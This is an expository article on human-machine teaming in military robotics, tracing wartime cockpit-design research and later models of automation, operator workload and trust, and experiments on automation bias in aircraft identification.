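# Human-machine teaming in military robotics: adapting operators to the technology or building the technology around operators

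## Two ways to fit soldiers and machines together

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and partly autonomous machines depend on each other to complete a task. In armed forces, the machines include ground robots, drones, air-defence systems and software that recommends targets. The operator is the soldier, sailor or pilot who directs or supervises the machine, as distinct from the commander who orders its use. Operator and machine rarely fit each other at first. A display may show more than a tired person can take in, or a weapon may act faster than anyone can follow. To improve the fit, an armed force can adapt the operator by changing selection, training, procedure or organisation, or it can design around the operator by changing the machine, its displays or the tasks it takes over. Most forces do some of both. The dispute is about which should come first and who should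 be held responsible when the fit fails.

That dispute is older than military robots. It took its modern form in the 1940s at Wright Field in Ohio, where US Army Air Forces psychologists began asking why trained pilots kept making the same mistakes.

### "Pilot error" and the cockpit

Until then, psychologists had worked mainly on choosing and training men for existing equipment, as Fitts (1947) observed in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*. The staffing reflected this. According to Roscoe (1997) in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, the air forces' psychology programme had about 200 officers, 750 enlisted men and 500 civilians in the summer of 1945. The branch at Wright Field that studied equipment design had 56 people in its first year.

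Responsibility for accidents followed the same division. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) quotes a 1947 report in which Paul Fitts, who led the branch, and his colleague Richard Jones described the custom. Engineers answered for accidents caused by broken or badly maintained equipment, while the people in charge of selection, training and operations answered for those caused by pilots' errors. So once an investigator had written "pilot error", the case went to people who could select or train pilots differently but could not change the aircraft.

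Fitts and Jones used interviews and written reports to collect 460 errors that pilots had made with cockpit controls. Pilots had operated the wrong control, forgotten a control, adjusted one badly or been unable to reach one. Practically all pilots reported such errors, "regardless of experience or skill", and Fitts and Jones concluded that better design and placement of controls could reduce them substantially.

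Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, did the same for 270 errors in reading instruments. They interviewed a hundred pilots, half individually and half in groups, and sent printed forms to others. Each pilot anonymously described an error he had made or seen someone else make. The most common mistake, described by 36 pilots, was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The dial had about 2,000 distinguishable intervals spread over three pointers, and a pilot in a hurry could read the hundreds correctly and the thousands wrongly. Most who did so thought they were higher than they were. One B-25 copilot, descending on a dark night, continued below the height where he should have levelled off until the captain took the controls.

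Experienced pilots made these errors too. Men flying as first pilot made 125 of the 270, and cadets made 48. This is good evidence that training had not removed the problem, but it doesn't show error rates, because nobody knows how many readings those same pilots got right. Fitts and Jones also assumed from the start that many pilot errors were really design faults, and they tested no new instruments in this study. They wrote that proper design should eliminate most of the errors, but only after a great deal more research. They thought their findings could improve selection and training as well.

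### Flaps and wheels

The best-known case from this period is that of Alphonse Chapanis, the first psychologist at the Wright Field laboratory according to *Alphonse Chapanis*, a short biography from the Association for Psychological Science. Roscoe writes that in 1943 Chapanis had to find out why crews of P-47 fighters and of B-17 and B-25 bombers so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps, the hinged wing surfaces that let an aircraft fly slowly. He noticed that the two controls were side by side and were usually identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. Chapanis had a small rubber-tired wheel attached to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control.

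*Lectures on Men and Machines* (Chapanis, Garner and colleagues, 1947), a course for naval engineering officers, argued that nobody can train all carelessness out of people, but a designer can allow for it. A squadron commander could reasonably have called the crews' slips a training fault, to be fixed with more drill or steadier copilots. The crews knew which switch was which and slipped because they were tired or hurried. The course repeated an airfield saying, "I reached for my flaps and got my wheels", and granted that many such errors were just carelessness.

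The comparison with the C-47 favours blaming the design over blaming the crews. Crews from the same air force, with similar training, did not make the same mistake in the C-47, and the obvious difference was the cockpit. The comparison is informal, since transport crews flew different missions under different strains, but training alone does not explain the difference.

The story has been exaggerated over time, however, and the claim that the new knobs all but ended the problem calls for caution. Roscoe wrote half a century later, largely from memory, and gave no count of accidents before and after the change. The passage on control design in the 1947 lectures covers the confusion and the use of shapes to prevent it, but not the rubber wheel. *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a thread on an enthusiasts' forum, includes doubts that the B-17s in service in 1943 still had the fault,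 though a forum is weak evidence. The fault itself is well documented. William Jenkins, a psychologist writing in Fitts's 1947 volume, listed confusion of flap and landing-gear controls among the most common causes of accidents.

Laboratory work by Joseph Weitz, in the same volume, provides better evidence for the principle. Weitz sat people at a mock-up with several levers and a panel of lights. The position of a red light relative to a green one indicated which lever to pull. A correct pull brought up the next pair of lights, and a wrong one switched them off for two seconds. Once people had learned one arrangement, Weitz moved the levers. With identical handles, performance dropped sharply, most of all in the first trial after the change. With handles whose shape and colour matched their function, the drop was small and not statistically significant. When a screen hid the levers, moving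 them hurt both groups, but people with shaped handles still did better than people with identical ones. Weitz did not vary the amount of practice, so his results cannot show whether training or design matters more. They do show that training can cause errors, because a habit learned in one cockpit can lead a pilot to reach for the wrong lever in another.

Design needs testing too, because some knob shapes work badly. Jenkins had 40 blindfolded pilots feel a knob for one second and then find it again among 25 shapes. They chose wrongly 12 percent of the time with bare hands and 19 percent in flying gloves.

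### Four means of closing the gap

A military can design the machine around the operator, or it can adapt the operator through selection, training, or procedure. For a whole force, procedure becomes doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight and use equipment. These four methods differ in cost, speed, and whose budget covers them.

| Means | Main cost | Time to take effect | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
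| Selection | Testing, and a smaller pool of recruits | The next intake | Personnel branches, and units left short of people |
| Training | Instructors, simulators and operators' time, for every intake | Weeks to months | Training commands and units |
| Procedure and doctrine | Little to issue, but time and attention at every use | Days for a local rule, years for doctrine | Operators, while they do the task |
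| Design | Little on the drawing board, a great deal once a fleet is in service | Years for a new machine, less for a small refit | Manufacturers and procurement budgets |

Selection works while a force needs few operators. Chapanis and colleagues pointed out that an air force could pick men to fit the plane when aircraft were scarce, but could no longer do so once it needed pilots by the thousand. The same limit applies to small drones, which armies now issue to ordinary infantry units. Training is not limited to small numbers in this way, but according to Roscoe, it has more to make up for when a system is harder to operate and selection is poorer.

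Changing the procedure is the quickest remedy. In *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a man who flies in a preserved B-17 describes a procedure for preventing pilots from confusing the flap and landing gear switches. The flying pilot calls for flaps or gear. The other pilot puts his fingers on the switch, but moves it only after the flying pilot has looked and said "verified". This requires no change to the hardware, but it takes a few seconds and some attention on every flight. A bad procedure can also make a good machine perform worse. The instruction book for the VG, a wartime naval radar display, told operators to keep the sweep line on the screen faint, partly because this made the tubes last longer. Chapanis and colleagues later reported experiments in which people detected targets best with the line near its brightest. With that setting and a couple of other changes, the VG was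 about as good as any other display.

Fitts wrote that minor equipment changes often improved performance far more than months of intensive training or careful screening. Chapanis and colleagues added that such changes cost very little at the design stage and save thousands of dollars in selection and training. Neither work supports the general claim with a table of costs, and the writers were making the case for their own new field. They also recorded design failures. Engineers had fitted radar displays with a cursor, a movable line meant to help operators read a target's direction. Tests on three displays found little or no gain in accuracy, and against fast aircraft the harm from the time spent on the cursor outweighed the gain. Roscoe's ranking seems about right: design can make the largest and most abrupt difference, commanders can more readily change selection and training, and new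 procedures bring faster but usually smaller gains.

Much of the later argument depends on the last column of the table. A manufacturer that saves money on a display does not pay for the longer training course that operators then need. Rules on human systems integration, the part of engineering and procurement that accounts for users and their limits, exist largely to correct this.

### The machines and the operator's part

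The controls that Fitts, Jones and Chapanis studied did nothing until an operator moved them. Newer machines do some of the sensing, steering or choosing, which changes the operator's work.

The operator's job changes least with a remotely driven ground robot, such as those used by bomb-disposal teams. The operator steers by hand and sees through a camera, but lacks the wide view, the sounds and the feel of the slope that a driver on board would have. A drone with automatic guidance needs less steering because the operator sets a route or marks a target and onboard software flies the aircraft. Some attack drones can complete the final approach after the radio link has failed.

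Air-defence systems such as the American Patriot can detect, classify and rank approaching objects and, in automatic mode, fire at them. The operator watches symbols on a screen and holds fire when the machine is wrong. A decision-support system detects, ranks or recommends, for example by using drone video and intercepted signals to list possible targets. It does not fire, and it formally leaves the decision to a person.

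The 1947 findings apply only partly to such machines. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the original questions to compare errors in flying, driving and using computers. The old categories of control error transferred well, and drivers and computer users made very similar errors. The categories of reading error transferred less well. The comparison did not cover weapons, but it suggests that a soldier who taps the wrong icon on a tablet is making a familiar kind of mistake, while misunderstandings of what a display means depend on the particular display and need to be studied case by case.

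### Terms for control, attention and trust

Writers on autonomous weapons classify control by what the operator must do for the machine to act. *In the loop* means that the machine acts only when a person approves, as when a missile launcher waits for a button press before each shot. *On the loop* means that it acts unless a person stops it, as when a ship's gun engages incoming missiles by itself while a sailor stands by to halt it. *Out of the loop* means that nobody can intervene, as when a drone that has lost contact goes on to search for and strike a target. *Supervisory control* means setting goals for an automated process and watching it instead of steering by hand, as when a pilot on the ground enters a route and a height and then monitors the flight. Theorists subdivide these arrangements further into levels of automation.

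An operator's ability to use the control that an arrangement allows depends partly on attention. *Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An air-defence operator has it if she sees a new track, recognises it as a friendly aircraft coming home and expects it to cross her sector in two minutes. *Workload* is the mental demand a task makes on a person, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire or by performance on a second task. If a soldier driving a robot through rubble answers the radio more and more slowly, his workload is rising.

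The remaining terms concern reliance on the machine's output. *Automation bias* is accepting that output when other available information shows it to be wrong, as when an operator confirms the label "hostile missile" for a track whose speed and height fit a friendly jet. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a correct output because it comes from a machine, as when an analyst ignores a warning of a buried bomb that he would have believed from a fellow soldier. *Calibrated trust* lies between the two and means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. For example, a crew might let the software classify tracks over open sea but check each one itself near a busy airport.

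### Accuracy and accountability

The most important outcomes that any change to operator or machine can affect are the accuracy of decisions to use force and accountability for those decisions. An inaccurate decision may kill civilians, cause a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces (fratricide), or leave a real attacker alone. Accountability depends on being able to identify a person who had the knowledge, the authority and a practical chance to decide otherwise, and to make that person answer for the result.

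A weapon might make few mistakes and still leave nobody accountable for them. The custom that Fitts and Jones described had the opposite problem, because somebody was always held accountable, but often for an error that a designer had made likely.

The phrase "in the loop" settles neither matter, because it describes only the controls a person is given. Suppose that decision-support software names a building as a target and an officer has twenty seconds to approve. The screen shows him only the recommendation and the image the software used, so he can't check it independently. The previous fifty recommendations looked sound, and he must give a written reason to refuse but not to approve. He approves, and the log records a human decision, although he has contributed almost nothing to it.

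Putting the operator on the loop would hardly help. Chapanis and colleagues put the simplest human reaction at about a fifth of a second, and working out whether a track is an enemy takes far longer. Roscoe added that people are poor at keeping watch, and that designers had therefore begun having machines monitor people. The supervisor of a weapon that is nearly always right must instead monitor the machine, through long stretches when nothing happens, and then has only a few seconds to notice a mistake.

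The pilots who misread their altimeters by 1,000 feet had full control of their aircraft, but they flew towards the ground because they misunderstood how high they were. An operator can likewise approve a strike while misunderstanding the situation. Approval involves judgement only if the operator could have recognised a wrong recommendation and had the time and authority to refuse it.

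## What theory predicts about dividing work between people and machines

An operator's approval is meaningful only if someone has worked out beforehand which parts of the job a person can do. Psychologists and engineers have tried to work this out in general terms since 1951. Most of their models come from civil aviation, industrial plants and laboratory robots, where operators don't face an adversary trying to deceive them. The models still help predict where the operator of a weapon will have difficulty, and whether a better machine or better training would help.

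### Fitts's list

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists compared people with the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with great force, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

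*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) explains that a designer who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. On a drone, software would hold the course and height, and a person would decide whether the men beside a truck are soldiers or farmers. Operators would then train mainly in making that judgement and spend little time on flying by hand.

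Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and machines now outperform people at much of what the group listed as human strengths. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could name conditions under which computers recognised faces and read lips better than people. Recognising patterns is now the main purpose of targeting software.

The group's advice on monitoring has held up better. They wrote that people become bored and inattentive during long quiet stretches and sometimes fall asleep. Someone who must take over in an emergency also needs to have understood the traffic just before the emergency began. The group concluded that machines should, as a rule, monitor people, and that an operator's work should be active and interesting. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected some readers to dispute the claim about monitoring and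 wanted research to settle it. An air-defence crew that watches a system in automatic mode is doing the kind of monitoring the group advised against.

Fitts has since acquired a reputation for wanting to re-engineer people. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) attributes to him a complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", but the line comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. Viteles quoted it in his foreword to illustrate the older habit of fitting people to equipment, then endorsed fitting equipment to people instead.

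### How automation changes the operator's job

In *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a person used to carry out. This definition suggests that the work stays the same while the worker changes. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject that idea in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title uses a nickname for lists like Fitts's ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so comparing people and machines function by function cannot show how they will work together.

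Suppose software takes over the steering of a drone. The operator no longer notices through the controls that the wind is rising or a motor is failing. Because he seems to have time to spare, his commander gives him three more drones to watch. He now has a new job rather than part of his old one. It consists mainly of dividing his attention, which his old course did not teach.

De Winter and Dodou trace another criticism of the list's logic through several writers. If someone can describe a task exactly, an engineer can in principle build a machine to do it. People are then left with the tasks nobody has managed to describe, which is an odd basis for designing a job or a course. Fitts saw the difficulty too, and by 1962 he was calling his own effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

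De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple and largely accurate account of how engineers divide work, giving routine tasks to the machine and the wider picture to the person. They treat it as a theory that explains choices already made, not as a guide to making them. This defence is reasonable, but it gives the designer of a new weapon little help. The objection to the list has a more definite consequence for training. A force that automates part of a job should analyse the new job from the beginning, not merely cut lessons from the old syllabus.

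### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

The best-known scale for the amount of automation comes from earlier work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank and has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the person finds out afterwards or not at all. In the terms used for weapons, the operator is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level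 6.

The table applies the four stages to an air-defence crew whose radar picks up an approaching aircraft.

| Stage | With little automation | With much automation | What the operator then needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The operator searches the radar picture for tracks | Software removes clutter and displays the tracks that remain | What the software may have removed |
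| Analysing it | The operator compares speed, height, route and identification signals | Software labels the track "hostile" | Which evidence produced the label, and what else could explain it |
| Choosing an action | The operator decides whether to engage and with which launcher | Software recommends an engagement and selects a missile | When to refuse |
| Carrying it out | The operator presses the button | The system fires unless the operator stops it | How to stop it, and how many seconds remain |

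A weapon can be heavily automated at the early stages and almost entirely manual at the last. A rule that only a person may fire governs only that last stage, and it does little for accuracy if software has already misidentified the aircraft.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a division of this kind with twelve professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to track, monitor and attack targets. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon. Tracking errors were highest when pilots did all the targeting by hand, so automating targeting helped them with the rest of their work. But tracking errors do not measure whether a pilot who controlled only the release would have noticed that the computer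 had identified the wrong target.

The model led to the prediction that as automation reaches later stages and higher levels, routine performance should improve and workload should fall, but operators should lose situation awareness and cope worse when the automation fails. Designers who accept this will automate information gathering more readily than the decision to fire. It also gives instructors a reason to keep teaching the analysis that the software now performs, since operators cannot judge the software's labels without knowing how to produce them.

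The engineer David Kaber doubted that the trade-off model was useful to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of these concerns. Even interpreted generously, the model predicts only the direction of an effect, not its size, so a navy could not use it to choose between level 5 and level 6 for a particular gun.

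### Bainbridge's argument about training

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a more automatic machine can need operators with more skill, not less. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks.

1. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator gets the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.
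2. What remains is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots one way and then the other. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice again.
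4. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture. People who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once has no time for that.
5. Operators take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions. At that moment they need more skill than average and a lighter load than average, and they are likely to have the opposite.
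6. Watching is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
7. An attentive watcher still cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer works faster and takes more into account. The watcher can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

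As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice on the job. When a plant rarely needs its operators to step in, simulators and instructors have to provide the experience that frequent alarms would otherwise give them. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Some steps in Bainbridge's argument have stronger evidence than others. She could cite experiments for the limit on attention and studies comparing novice with practised operators. The first step is a generalisation about designers, and she offered no measurements to show that training costs rise with reliability. The conclusion also assumes that the operator will have to take over. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response.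 If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued that they should not build the plant.

For a weapon, the nearest equivalent to shutting down is holding fire. Holding fire does little harm when an unidentified aircraft wanders off course in peacetime, but it may lead to the loss of a ship when a missile is approaching. A crew might therefore do well for years without the skills to take over from the machine and then need them badly.

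Bainbridge thought simulator training had limits. Instructors cannot simulate unknown faults, so they have to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also reported a worry that the first people to monitor automated plants were drawing on skills from years of manual control, which their successors would lack. If that applies to drones, a force could run a supervised fleet successfully while its former pilots are still serving, then see performance fall as they leave, even though the machines have not changed.

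Her argument also implies that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must reach them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even when a faster method exists. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a system that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control the fault. The FAA standard requires an active role for users because people cannot stay aware of what a system is doing if they only watch it.

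### Observability, predictability and directability

Researchers who study teams of people and software have turned this kind of advice into requirements for the machine. *Observability* means people can see the machine's status, what information it has and what it is about to do. *Predictability* means they can foresee its behaviour well enough to plan their own. *Directability* means they can change what it does, even after it has started.

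A drone searching a road for rocket launchers is observable if the operator's screen shows which vehicle it is following, what evidence it used to classify that vehicle, and whether ice is forming on the camera. It is predictable if it always circles when the classification is uncertain and always turns back at the same battery level. It is directable if the operator can exclude a street from the search or call off an attack during the final approach.

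The Boeing 737 MAX, an example from Hollnagel and Dekker, lacked the first two qualities. To make the new aircraft handle like earlier versions, the manufacturer added software that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It insisted that pilots moving from those versions needed no extra training. The pilots did not know the software existed, and two aircraft crashed. Design and training failed together because the manufacturer treated a design feature as a reason to omit the training that would have revealed it.

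Meeting the requirements gives the operator more to do. More information on the screen takes more attention, and Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Two of the requirements can also fail at once. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can neither observe the drone nor direct it, and can rely only on its predictability, which has to come from testing and from limits set before launch.

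Predictability also depends on the operator, who learns how a drone behaves by working with it. If the manufacturer then changes the software, some of that knowledge becomes wrong, and the operator may not know which part. Instructors as well as engineers therefore need to be involved in each update.

### How many robots one person can handle

Armies hope that one operator will be able to run several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich offer a way to estimate how many. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without attention after an instruction, before it needs help, perhaps because it has reached a turning or met an obstacle. The operator then needs some time to get it going again, which is called *interaction time*.

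One robot takes up this share of the operator's time:

interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

The number of robots that would fill all of the operator's time is the inverse of that share:

robots per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot runs on its own for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. While it runs, the operator can attend to four other robots for 15 seconds each, so one operator can handle five robots in total (60 ÷ 15 + 1). Olsen and Goodrich call this number *fan-out*, as do Olsen and Wood in *Fan-out*.

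Designers can raise the number by making the robot more autonomous or the controls quicker. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, consider the two together, which makes sense because a loss in one can cancel a gain in the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts orders written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but the operator would spend so long writing the orders that nothing would be gained. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, simply because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

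Training also affects both quantities. A practised operator gives instructions faster. An operator who does not trust the robot intervenes much sooner than necessary, which shortens its neglect time in practice.

Five is a best case because it assumes that no robot needs help while the operator is busy with another. If all five stop at once, the operator reaches the last one only after a minute. If no robot can safely wait more than 30 seconds, the operator can handle only three. The operator also has to recall where each robot is and what it was doing. If that adds 10 seconds to each exchange, the formula gives 60 ÷ 25 + 1, or 3.4. Interaction time tends to grow with the size of the group because there is more to remember.

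Jamming can affect both parts of the formula. Suppose that a poor link stretches each exchange to 30 seconds, and that the robots lose their bearings and stop after 30 seconds instead of 60. The formula then gives 30 ÷ 30 + 1, or two robots. Olsen and Goodrich compare a communication delay to neglect by the operator. This suggests a partial remedy, since a robot that can operate safely for longer without attention will also be less affected by a bad link.

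A more serious difficulty for weapons is that the estimate depends on what counts as acceptable performance, and Olsen and Goodrich admit that a measure taken while the robot is working can be badly wrong. A robot moving fast towards its goal may be heading into a dead end. Similarly, a drone closing quickly on the wrong vehicle looks effective. If checking a target properly takes two minutes, the formula gives 60 ÷ 120 + 1, which is 1.5, so the operator can handle one drone. A commander who assigns five because the operator can keep five moving has in effect decided that nobody will check the targets properly. Trials that count how many robots an operator kept busy may therefore overstate how many the operator could handle while checking targets properly.

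### Whether people or machines should adapt

People can usually learn a new routine faster than a factory can rebuild a radar. This is important in war because an enemy who finds out what a machine is designed to detect will change his decoys, routes or radio frequencies. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that even without an enemy, designers' idea of the job never quite matches the actual work, and systems function largely because people compensate for the mismatch.

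In heart surgery, for example, staff who had received new patient-monitoring equipment could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the standard display. They developed an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, labelling channels and zeroing sensors before each operation to bring up a screen that suited them, which they came to call the "normal" screen.

The kind of training matters if crews must handle surprises. Hollnagel and Dekker recall an old comparison with Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut them short to fit his bed. Training can restrict people to a prescribed routine or extend what they can do. Only the second kind prepares an air-defence crew for a decoy it has never seen. A force that trains its crews only to follow the display loses much of the flexibility it needs them for.

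This case has two weaknesses. People learn faster than factories rebuild hardware, but a manufacturer can sometimes change software within days. Workarounds also hide the effort they require. The hospital staff had to repeat their routine before every operation, and as long as they did, the equipment appeared to work.

The case for changing the machine rests on limits that practice does not remove. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applied even to people who were trying hard. Fitts's 1951 report cites flight tests in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls after seeing their instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second covers about a kilometre in that time. Bainbridge allowed that heavily practised responses can "buy time", but instructors can train people only for failures they have foreseen.

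Crews also rotate home, and the force then has to train their replacements, perhaps in the middle of a campaign, whereas a better display stays with the weapon. The gain from a better display can be large. According to the 1951 report, replacing the dial on the altimeter from Fitts and Jones's study cut the frequency of 1,000-foot errors in experiments by a factor of more than ten. However, reading an altitude is an unusually stable task. The designer knew exactly what the pilot needed to know, and nobody was trying to falsify the reading.

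So the better remedy depends on why the operator is likely to fail. More training is mostly a waste of money if the cause is a fixed human limit in a predictable task. But a well-trained person is the best protection available in a situation that nobody foresaw, because the designer cannot have provided for it. Supervising an automatic weapon against an inventive enemy involves both problems, since hours in which nothing happens are followed by something new. Shorter watches and more active work would help a little, but limiting where and when the weapon can fire automatically may be more effective.

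### Teammate or tool

People and machines that depend on each other can be seen as a team, and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine took this view in *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 report for the US Air Force. The report discussed shared situation awareness, trust and joint training much as a psychologist would for a human crew, and called for research on each. It held that people should be in charge of the team, for both practical and ethical reasons.

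Critics of the teammate idea think the word "teammate" does harm. Unlike a human teammate, a targeting program doesn't understand the purpose of an order or care whether the mission succeeds, and it can't be punished for a reckless act. An operator who thinks of it as a colleague may credit it with common sense that it lacks. These critics argue that designers should build powerful tools that extend what a person can do, with more automation and more human control at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich wanted "effective servants" and had no interest in creating new forms of life.

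Dekker and Woods wanted designers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how people and automation can get along together. De Winter and Dodou cite the engineering objections that engineers still have to decide which functions to automate and that nobody has yet explained in usable terms what cooperation with a machine means. Observability, predictability and directability partly explain it, but people would also want all three from a good tool.

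Those who see the machine as a teammate and those who see it as a tool may want much the same design for a particular display. They differ more over initiative. Unlike a tool, a teammate should sometimes act without being told or object to an order. Military comparisons with a dog and its handler, or with a subordinate under mission command, raise the same issue. For decisions to use force, calling the machine a tool has one clear advantage because it leaves no doubt that people are responsible. Research on teams is still useful for working out who needs which information and when.

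### What theory alone cannot settle

None of these models gives the rates that an armed force would need in order to choose. They predict that operators will miss some wrong labels, but not what share a given crew will miss. Bainbridge explained why skills fade but did not say how many simulator hours a month would preserve them. De Winter and Dodou note that many of the more detailed models for dividing work have been tested only in laboratories, and that some need complicated calculations even for simple tasks.

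The models also do not specify how to weigh one error against another. A setting that prevents fratricide may let more enemy missiles through, and someone with authority has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. Theory can show that an operator had no practical chance to refuse a recommendation, but whether the commander, the manufacturer or the ministry that bought the system should be held responsible for the result is a legal and moral question.

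Choosing between a month of training and a new display depends partly on measuring which one reduces mistakes more. To compare them, researchers have to give similar operators the same task with the same faulty machine, improve the training for some and the display for others, and count each group's mistakes.

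## What experiments show about judging a machine's advice

In experiments on advice, participants usually answer the same question twice. For example, a participant decides whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, then sees the machine's answer and may change his own. Because the first answer shows what he would have decided alone, researchers can separate the effect of the advice from his skill at the task.

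Experimenters record automation bias when a participant switches from a right first answer to the machine's wrong one, and algorithm aversion when a participant keeps a wrong first answer after the machine has offered the right one. If the participant and the machine agree from the start, the round tests neither. Aversion is harder to measure than bias, because a participant may keep a wrong answer out of self-confidence and would have ignored a human adviser too. Some experiments therefore also present the same advice as coming from a person.

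### How accurate the pair can be

Suppose a machine identifies 90 of every 100 aircraft correctly and an operator working alone identifies 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the 100 aircraft divide as follows.

| Operator's first answer | Machine's advice | Aircraft | To end up right, the operator must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Keep the answer |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | Switch |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Keep the answer |
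| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Overturn an answer on which both agree |

An operator who always follows the machine gets 90 right, and one who always ignores it gets 80. If he could settle every disagreement correctly, he would get 98, which is why having a person check the machine is appealing. But the machine is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, so he does better than the machine alone only if he settles at least 19 of them correctly.

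An operator who defers to the machine in half the disagreements, at random, gets 72 + 9 + 4, or 85, right answers. The pair is then more accurate than the operator alone but less accurate than the machine alone. Training that halved his automation bias would raise the total to 87. Training that halved his aversion would raise it to 89.5, a larger gain because the machine is right in most disagreements. Only halving both, for a total of 91.5, would make the pair more accurate than the machine alone.

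This calculation counts all mistakes equally, which no air-defence commander would do. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. If the same blurred image misleads both, checking helps less. In the extreme case, the operator is wrong about every aircraft that the machine gets wrong, and the best possible total is 90. An operator with a second source of evidence, such as a radio call or a flight plan, may therefore add more than one who has only practised longer on the image that the machine uses.

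### Nine thousand adults and an aircraft quiz

The largest experiment on this question in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults from the general public. They came from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, with about 1,000 from each country.

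Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds to look, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

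Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, how often they switched depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Skill at the task also mattered. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched for the algorithm 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had identified none correctly.

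The curve measures reliance, whether or not it helped. Switching from a wrong answer to the machine's right one counted the same as switching from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. Horowitz and Kahn separated the two for participants who had done poorly during practice. Among those participants' switches between right and wrong answers, the share that ended on the right answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people choose which advice to take.

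There are reasons not to build a training programme on the curve. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs from 0 to 1, so the falling end of the curve is based on relatively few people. The experiment did not assign participants their knowledge of AI, so those who had it may have differed in other ways. Participants also identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice.

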